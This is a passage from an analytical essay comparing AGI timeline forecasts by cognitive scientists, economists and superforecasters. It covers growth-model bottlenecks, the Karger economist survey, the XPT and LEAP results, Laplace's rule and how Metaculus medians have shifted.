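Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as stated. As he says, it doesn't establish the opposite, because nobody has proved that human behavior is tractable to learn. The theorem therefore gives forecasters no reason to move their dates earlier or later.

### The case that learning is enough

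A rival tradition in cognitive science, connectionism, has long expected neural networks to succeed. Its founding text is *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their research group, which included Geoffrey Hinton. Connectionists hold that a mind's knowledge lies in the strengths of many simple connections, and that a general learning method can set those strengths from experience. One of the group's networks learned the past tenses of regular and irregular English verbs without being given any rules. For a while it made errors that children make, such as adding "-ed" to irregular verbs. If abilities that seem to need rules can be learned this way, progress depends mainly on network size and the amount of data.

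Mitchell cites a remark by Hinton about network size as an example of the all-in-the-brain mistake. Hinton said that human-level understanding of documents would probably need human-level resources. The brain has trillions of connections and the biggest networks then had billions, but he was sure that "the hardware people" would close the gap. Combined with a growth rate, this kind of argument yields a date. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, so closing it would take 20 years if the largest networks doubled in size every two years, or five years if they doubled every six months.

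The psychologist Steven Piantadosi made the most direct attack on the idea of inborn knowledge in March 2023, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that children hear too little speech to work out grammar from it, so they must be born with much of its structure. Piantadosi replied that language models start with no grammar and still learn to write fluent, grammatical sentences about things nobody has written about before, so a general learner can acquire grammar from examples. For a forecaster, this removes inborn grammar from the list of things that engineers supposedly have to discover and build in.

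Piantadosi's critics point out that language models get far more data than children do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while developers train large models on more than ten trillion, about 100,000 times as many. This is a serious objection to using the models as a theory of how children learn language, although researchers have since found that small models can learn a fair amount of grammar from 100 million words or fewer. Chomsky has also argued that language models reveal nothing about human language because they learn impossible languages just as well as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in 2024 by training small models on scrambled versions of English, which the models learned less well than ordinary English.

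The data gap matters less for forecasting dates than for linguistics, because developers can supply the extra text and a model that learns language inefficiently still learns it. The gap matters more for forecasts about work that leaves few records, such as household repairs. Nobody has trillions of examples of that work to supply, so Chollet's point about efficiency is strongest there.

Some researchers now think psychology should learn from AI. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, an essay by a researcher in both fields, puts the scale and richness of a learner's experience first among the lessons. The researcher expects some colleagues to disagree strongly with almost any claim in the essay.

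### The claim that human-level AI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. The four, who all work at the University of California, are a philosopher, a machine-learning researcher, a linguist and a specialist in data science and philosophy. They take individual people as the standard, and argue that since no person knows everything or can do every job, AGI shouldn't have to either. According to Johnson's article for the university, they ask for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each.

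Chen's group arranges the evidence in tiers. The lowest consists of basic literacy and ordinary conversation, including the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The expert tier requires gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The group thinks leading models have passed both of these tiers. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, a standard that nearly all humans would fail.

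Chen and colleagues answer the argument from embodiment with the example of Stephen Hawking, who lost almost all movement and communicated through text and synthesized speech without becoming less intelligent. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without a body, since he grew up with the full use of his. Language models are better evidence that it can, if one agrees that they are intelligent.

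Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disagree. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests are weak evidence of it. Similar behavior can have different causes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs the birds had not seen before, but nobody inferred that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent experiment, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

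The finding about confidence is useful because it identifies a difference that matters in practice. Other parts of the reply quickly became outdated. It describes AI's mathematical results as isolated and largely recombinations of known techniques, which is hard to defend given the hundreds of open problems solved since then.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. AGI has arrived by Chen's definition, but LEAP's is much stricter, so someone could agree with Chen and still accept the panel's median date of 2050. In a debate about scaling with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker called the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless. If he is right, a date for AGI is meaningful only when tied to a list of tasks.

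### Who changed their mind after GPT-4

Five prominent researchers spoke about AI both before and after GPT-4, but only Hinton and Marcus gave numerical forecasts.

| | Before GPT-4 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI smarter than people is 30 to 50 years away, or more | May 2023: 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Human-level AI is too distant to worry about | Mid-2023: AI may soon eclipse humanity |
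| Gary Marcus | 2022: offers to bet against AGI by the end of 2029 | December 2026: no AGI in 2027 |
| Alison Gopnik | 2022: language models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries | 2025: the same |
| Melanie Mitchell | 2021: AI lacks common sense and humanlike abstraction | 2024: models' reasoning is still fragile on unfamiliar problems |

If the middle of each range stands for his best guess, Hinton cut his expected wait from about 40 years to about 12, a reduction of roughly 70%. That is twice the proportion by which ESPAI's respondents cut theirs. He had previously assumed that networks would need to approach the brain's size, but GPT-4, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections, seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person. He began to suspect that the networks' learning method was better than the brain's. He also noted that identical copies of a model can each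 learn something different and pool the results, which people can do only slowly, by talking.

Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had spent his career arguing that analogy and a sense of self are central to thought. In 2022 he published nonsense questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, because programs were reaching goals he had thought remote. He now expected more of future models but was still critical of current ones. That summer he complained in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name sounded nothing like him.

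Marcus has not changed his diagnosis and remains skeptical about dates. In November, he repeated in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that language models are unreliable, and pointed to studies in which companies saw little return on their spending. He allowed that the models might be improving, though perhaps too slowly to justify the investment. In December he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to a Turkish news report, Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. The median LEAP expert would presumably agree with that prediction.

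Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, thinks that asking when language models will become intelligent is the wrong question. She sees them as a way for people to draw on what others have written, like print or libraries. Children, by contrast, experiment on the world and discover things that nobody told them. In a 2023 paper, she and two colleagues reported that children did better than language models at finding new uses for everyday objects, such as using a teapot to draw a circle. In 2025 she restated her view of language models in *Science* with a political scientist, a sociologist and a statistician. This view implies that progress in language models is little evidence of when AGI will arrive, but it applies less well to agents that run experiments and learn from the results.

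In 2024 Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested her diagnosis by giving people and GPT models puzzles about strings of letters, such as what "ijkl" should become if "abcd" becomes "abce". They then repeated the puzzles with the alphabet in a made-up order. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. This was good evidence that those models relied partly on familiar material. It doesn't settle how later models reason, and it is little help in predicting how long the weakness will last.

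### One survey, and the trouble with famous names

The nearest thing to discipline-wide data comes from neuroscientists, who answered a different question. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Most of the questions were about how brains store memories. The survey also asked when someone would first create a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of an animal's brain so close that its behavior is indistinguishable from the original's. The median answers were:

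| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date for human brain emulation is 78 years later than the one machine-learning researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The two dates are compatible because emulation is only one route to human-level AI, and probably among the hardest. It requires mapping a brain in great detail and knowing how its cells behave, neither of which is needed to build a language model. But human-level AI should speed up neuroscience, so a respondent who expected it by the 2040s and emulation in 2125 would have to believe that emulation would take some 80 more years even with AI's help. It seems more likely that many respondents either expected human-level AI later or didn't take it into account.

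The dates are rough because respondents chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists replied, and only 7.3% of a larger group who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have particularly attracted emulation enthusiasts. The survey ran once, after GPT-4, so it can't show whether neuroscientists changed their minds.

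There is no similar survey about AGI, so accounts of what cognitive scientists think tend to rely on a few famous skeptics. Journalists and conference organizers look for people with strong, clear positions, so they rarely contact a psychologist with no particular view of AI. Even a fair count of those who speak publicly would reveal little about the rest. If 100 out of 10,000 cognitive scientists wrote about AI and 70 of them were skeptical, the other 9,900 could still lean either way.

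The profession's publications show a wider range of views than the skeptics' alone. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?* introduces a 2026 special issue in which van Rooij and Guest warn that combining psychology with AI creates "a perfect storm". In the same issue, the Stanford psychologist Judith Fan presents generative AI as a powerful tool for studying how people create pictures, stories and music. Neither position is a forecast.

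It isn't obvious whom to count as a cognitive scientist. Hinton took his first degree in psychology and helped to found connectionism, yet most comparisons list him as a machine-learning researcher. Mitchell and Chollet trained in computing and engineering, but their arguments are usually grouped with those of cognitive scientists. If a comparison assigned people to fields by their arguments, much of the disagreement it found between fields would result from that sorting.

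## Economists: capability is only the first step

Economists rarely name a year for AGI. They usually ask how AI will affect output, wages and jobs. The answer depends on what AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much its work adds to total output. An economist who forecasts slow growth may have doubts about any of the three.

Most economists start from the fact that US income per person has grown steadily, by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and may well speed up growth, but he expects the large gains to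 come late.

### The bottleneck argument

Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, each needing an hour of work, and ten workers do one task each. They make one unit an hour. AI then takes over nine tasks at almost no cost. If the nine displaced workers can't do the tenth task, output stays at one unit an hour. If they all learn it, output rises to ten units an hour. It can't go higher, however good the AI becomes at the other nine tasks.

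Economists call the tenth task a bottleneck or weak link. In this example, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, allow some substitution by writing total output as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They assume that σ is below 1, which makes every task essential. With an infinite amount of every task but one, Y would equal the amount of that one task.

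If AI makes some tasks free while the labor and machines used on the others stay the same, output grows by a factor of (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)), where s is the share of spending that used to go to the free tasks. The result depends heavily on σ:

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output grows by a factor of, if σ = 0.2 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 10 |
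| 99% | 3.16 | 100 |

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would add little to GDP, as the first row shows. The second row matches Jones's result that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports this result.

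That figure is low partly because the calculation assumes displaced workers produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would rise from 19% to about 138%. Few accountants could work as electricians next month, but many could learn other work within a decade. The choice of σ matters just as much. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and if σ is above 1, no task is essential and the bottleneck argument fails.

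Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to US history and estimate that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. (They dated each task's automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call heroic.) If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts automating as fast as the computer industry has, bottlenecks delay explosive growth but don't prevent it, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

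Critics think the delay will be much shorter. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas as raising productivity across all tasks, when companies have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. Their model also leaves out AI that improves AI and digital workers that companies can multiply faster than people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

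The digital-worker objection seems the most serious. In the ten-task example, the tenth task limits output only until AI can do it too. High-level machine intelligence, as ESPAI defines it, would leave no such task, although land, energy and regulation could still hold production back. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for the years before human-level AI, and it is little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

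### Why new technologies take decades to pay off

Even when a technology works, firms have to reorganize around it. Factory owners at first used electric motors to turn the same shafts that steam engines had turned. The larger gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings to suit the work. In a talk with the same title as his essay, Jones says that electricity and computers changed the economy over about 50 years. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that today's language models spread so recently that any lasting effect would probably take years to appear in employment or productivity data.

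This history is good evidence about tools that people must learn to use, but weaker evidence about AI that could plan a company's reorganization itself or run a new company without an established company's habits.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to make it. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists his assumptions:

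1. AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy.
2. Firms could profitably automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Automating a task would save 27% of its labor costs.

Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%. Labor is a little over half of all costs, so the total gain falls to 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then cut the ten-year estimate to less than 0.53%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

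Acemoglu's estimate is now dated, because it rested on what AI seemed able to do around the release of GPT-4. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models. He estimated what a limited set of uses would be worth within a decade and did not try to predict when AGI would arrive.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put figures from other studies into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times as much. A more radical reply drops the assumption that AI will take over only a few percent of tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated in 2024 that if machines could do all work within 20 years, growth would rise to about 18% a year and wages would fall by about 85%. Labor is scarce today because nobody can quickly produce more workers. Machines that could do every job would remove that limit, since the economy could build more of them and use their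 output to build still more. If they also did research, they could improve their own designs.

Acemoglu's and Korinek's numbers are further apart than their views on economics, because Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks and Korinek assumed it would affect all of them. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts range from 0.1% to 30% extra growth a year. The top figure matches a model from the research group Epoch AI, but the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't expect 30% growth within ten years.

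Acemoglu has since turned to how AI should be designed. In 2026, he, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed a framework for "pro-worker AI", which concerns human expertise and jobs rather than the growth rate. ShanghaiTech University's *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变*, a Chinese review of the economics of AI, discusses the framework.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September, uses one model to compare three possible futures. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the substantial scenario, it is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, it is 32% higher, the economy is growing by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to these scenarios.

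The extreme scenario assumes that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, so bottlenecks remain, but they don't prevent very fast growth. AI-assisted research adds surprisingly little by 2030 because physical tasks such as experiments slow it down. This effect could be larger, since the model leaves out robotics and some ways research could speed up automation.

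### What economists forecast when told how good AI will be

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 staff at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents judged how likely three levels of AI ability were by the end of 2030:

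- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It reviews scientific literature as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all five-day freelance programming jobs and help run laboratories, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

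The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely anyone uses it. Respondents forecast the economy in each scenario, then gave an overall forecast that allowed for all three. The economists' answers were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% | |
| Yearly GDP growth, five years to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
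| Yearly GDP growth, five years to 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.1% | 61.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

These are median answers, except for the probabilities. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in early 2025. The economists expect it to fall to 58.3% by 2050 overall, and to 55% in the rapid scenario, where they expect AI to be responsible for about 10 million lost jobs.

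Most economists expect AI to advance a lot but the economy to stay nearly normal. They most often attributed this to slow and uneven adoption, but also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and electricity. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist only 24% of working hours in 2030. This helps explain why their growth forecast is far below the 15% in Korinek's extreme scenario, where AI has taken over almost half of cognitive work.

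An economy whose annual growth gradually rose to 3.5% would still be 25% larger in 2050 than one that stayed at 2.5%. But 3.5% is far below the 30% that some writers on explosive growth discuss.

The groups differ most about the distant future. In the next table, "AI experts" combines company staff and policy researchers:

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth to 2050, overall | Growth to 2050, rapid | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, rapid |
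|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same chance of substantial progress by 2030, but they disagreed about the consequences of the rapid scenario. AI experts expected growth by 2050 to be 1.8 percentage points higher than economists did, and they expected unemployment of 8%, compared with the economists' 6%. Forecasts varied more within each group than between the groups.

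The survey's sample is weaker than its carefully written questions. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the category of well-known economists. Karger's team weighted the answers for experience and region, but this changed the results little. The survey's website also prominently displayed historical data, which may have pulled forecasts toward past trends.

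### The disagreement is mostly about effects

Karger's team broke down the spread in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 by source. About 84% was uncertainty within individual forecasts, since each economist gave a wide range. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about AI progress for only 0.3%. For labor force participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement accounted for 39.7% and 0.2%.

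Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3%. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But most economists expect only about one extra percentage point of growth in the rapid scenario, so raising its probability from 10% to 30% would raise their overall forecast by about 0.2 percentage points.

The calculation understates disagreement about progress because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. Two economists who disagree only about which of those is more likely will therefore seem to disagree about AI's effects. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so correcting this would probably move only about two of the 16 percentage points. The breadth of the rapid scenario is a bigger problem, because one economist may have imagined AI that barely qualified and another something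 far more powerful.

Cunningham had studied published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that economists disagree mainly about AI, not economics. Both conclusions can be right, because the published forecasts assume very different levels of automation, whereas Karger's team gave everyone the same three descriptions. Once people must assume that AI is very capable, their disagreement about the economy becomes visible.

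### A low growth forecast is not a late AGI date

A growth forecast combines the chance that AGI arrives with the growth that would follow. Suppose Lena gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and expects growth of 3.5% with it and 2% without it. Tomás gives it a 5% chance but expects growth of 20% with it and 2% without it. Lena's average forecast is 2.75% and Tomás's is 2.9%, so he forecasts faster growth even though he thinks AGI is a tenth as likely.

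Public debate often confuses what AI will be able to do with how it will affect the economy. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes Bill Gates's prediction that within ten years AI will make humans unnecessary for most things. It responds that AI's effects over the decade will probably be modest and may help with slow productivity growth. Gates's claim is about capability and ITIF's is about the economy, so both could be right if firms adopt AI slowly.

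The economists' 14% chance of rapid progress was a forecast of AI's abilities, before any judgment about productivity. A reader who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, showed the same confusion in thinking the 14% was too low because economists treat AI as a way of making existing work more productive.

Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) made a different mistake. It opened by reporting that economists predict substantial gains and significant job losses, although they forecast the largest changes for a scenario they gave a 14% chance.

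LEAP is a better guide to economists' timelines because it asks them for AGI dates directly. Their answers are close to those of other experts. Some evidence also suggests that economists have begun to take advanced AI more seriously. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a newspaper report that most economists still see little sign of AI disrupting the job market but now think it could happen soon. The economist Tom Cunningham, who had worked on AI for two years, admits in *Taking AGI Literally* (2026) that until recently he hadn't really asked what would happen if computers could do everything people can.

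Growth forecasts may not reveal such changes. In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample, but the median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both. Some of the difference on rapid progress may reflect who was on each panel.

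## Superforecasters: from base rates to faster revision

Superforecasters, like economists, start from history. To predict whether a government will fall this year, a superforecaster first finds out how often similar governments fall, then considers what is unusual about this one. Forecasters call that frequency the base rate and the set of similar cases the reference class. Superforecasters also expect the status quo to last unless something specific threatens it, and they revise their forecasts often, usually by a few percentage points at a time.

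These habits did well in IARPA's forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, selecting the best forecasters, training people, putting them in teams and weighting their answers all beat a simple average of the crowd. But AGI by the stricter definitions has no precedents from which to calculate a base rate, unlike the fall of a government, which happens fairly often.

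### A base rate for something that has never happened

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that can handle this. If people have tried for n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (n + 2)

AI became a field of research in 1956, so by the end of 2022 it had gone n = 66 years without AGI, and the chance of AGI in 2023 was 1 in 68, or 1.5%. The chance over the next k years is k / (n + k + 1), which gives 11% by 2030 and 36% by 2060.

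When n is 0, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which nobody should have believed about AGI in 1956. A forecaster who thinks 1 in 300 was more sensible can replace the 2 with 300, which lowers the chance for 2023 to 0.3%.

Other reference classes give a higher figure. AI researchers have often set goals that looked impossible, such as beating the world chess champion, and later reached them. One could assume that half of such goals are reached within 20 years. Another approach is to count research effort instead of years. If effort always grows by 10% a year, researchers will do more work in the eight years after 2022 than in all the years before.

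| Reference class | Chance in 2023 | By 2030 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of AI research, starting at 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2% | 9% |
| Years of AI research, starting at 1 in 2 | 1.5% | 11% | 36% |
| Hard goals in AI, half reached within 20 years | 3.4% | 24% | 73% |
| Research effort, growing by 10% a year | 9% | 53% | 97% |

The assumptions are invented, but forecasters do disagree about which past to use. In the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, one team said its members split mainly over whether to rely on recent trends or "the long view", meaning some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had mostly failed. Another team noted that the field had often achieved "impossible" tasks within a decade or two. Semi-informative priors, a more elaborate method related to Laplace's rule, also came up and gave an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

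A low starting point also means that the first few surprises move a forecast only slightly, though several together can move it a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance by 2030, then sees a new model that was three times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to about 6%. After four such surprises it should be 62%, provided that each one is new evidence and not a repeat of an earlier one.

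### What superforecasters expected in 2022

The XPT produced the first AI timelines from superforecasters who had a financial reason to be accurate. It ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone and in teams, and could win prizes for well-argued explanations. Questions about distant dates such as 2100 could not be resolved in time to pay participants, so the organizers rewarded them for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

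Two questions bear directly on timelines. One was when a single system would pass four tests: fool determined judges in a two-hour conversation, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the sort used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less. The other was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

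| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a system passing the four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine answered the other, so the last column is close to anecdotal. The gap between superforecasters and experts of all kinds is based on more people, but still only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 24 experts. 80,000 Hours wrongly says the four tests included robotics. The forecast was therefore for a less demanding system than that comparison implies, which makes 2060 a more conservative forecast than it seems. The typical superforecaster gave the system only a 5% chance of arriving by 2035.

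The superforecasters' medians imply a yearly chance of AGI that rises over time, whereas Laplace's rule makes it fall, so they were not simply applying a base rate. Someone who held all three of their median views about Bostrom would put the yearly chance at about 0.1% up to 2030, 1% from then until 2050 and 2% in the second half of the century, about a twentyfold rise overall. The superforecasters evidently expected AI to transform itself eventually, but not soon, and their expectation that the status quo would last lowered their forecasts mainly in the first eight years.

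Their written arguments fit this. Hadshar quotes teams who thought that AGI would need new breakthroughs, that most human behavior isn't recorded in a form machines can learn from, and that experts tend to be too optimistic about their own fields. Some also doubted that any company would want one product with exactly the abilities the four tests require, so nobody might bother to teach a capable system an old Atari game. But one team noted that if the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and "the rumored upcoming advances of GPT-4" continued, a machine might pass the conversation test within a decade.

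A follow-up survey between November and February produced even later dates. Superforecasters gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labor entirely or would change the world as much as if it could. Only about 26% gave that outcome at least a 50% chance, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, and these answers are hard to reconcile. This time there was no reward for accuracy and no discussion, and I would not be surprised if many people spent only a minute on it.

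Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially moved the other on the tournament's long-run risks in four months of argument. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since no result would arrive soon enough to embarrass them. On the date for the four tests, the spread of superforecasters' answers shrank by 38%, while the few AI experts moved further apart.

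### The same people nine months apart

The XPT can't show whether superforecasters changed their minds, because it happened once. The LEAP panel can. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, its members forecast how much AI will matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ten-point ranking of inventions. Credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 (century), agriculture is a 9 (millennium) and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times:

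| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between them roughly in half. In 2025 their most common choice for the likeliest level was "technology of the decade", and by 2026 it was "technology of the century". However, about 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

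Superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than the experts do. Their median year, again assuming arrival before 2100, is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. LEAP's first round had no question about AGI dates, so nobody knows when the order reversed. A three-year difference is small for a date two decades away, but in the XPT the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts'.

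Forecasts of harm show a similar reversal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gives a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert.

### The Metaculus record

Surveys measure opinion at most once or twice a year. Metaculus users can change their forecasts whenever they like, so the forecasts on its two AGI questions are the only near-continuous record of how a crowd reacted to new models. The users are volunteers, not certified superforecasters, but the site scores them on accuracy.

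The easier question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints its rules. A single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, beat three quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

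The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, expert-level answers across many subjects, interview-level programming, and robotic skill good enough to assemble a model car from instructions. As The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains, a single system again has to do everything. The median dates have moved like this:

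| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | October 2026 | January 2032 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

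Most of the fall came before ChatGPT. The harder date moved 17 years nearer during 2022, and another nine by the spring of 2023. The two drops are about equal in proportion, since the expected wait halved from 35 years to 17 and then halved again. GPT-4 can't have caused the whole fall, because the crowd had already reacted to a run of models in the spring of 2022, including Google's PaLM.

Some of that reaction may have come from new forecasters. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported that the date for the easier question had moved six years closer, to 2036, and a reader pointed out that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. Another reader noted that the date had been as early as 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021. The crowd wasn't revising in small steps, since its forecast moved 15 years later and then most of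 the way back in under two years.

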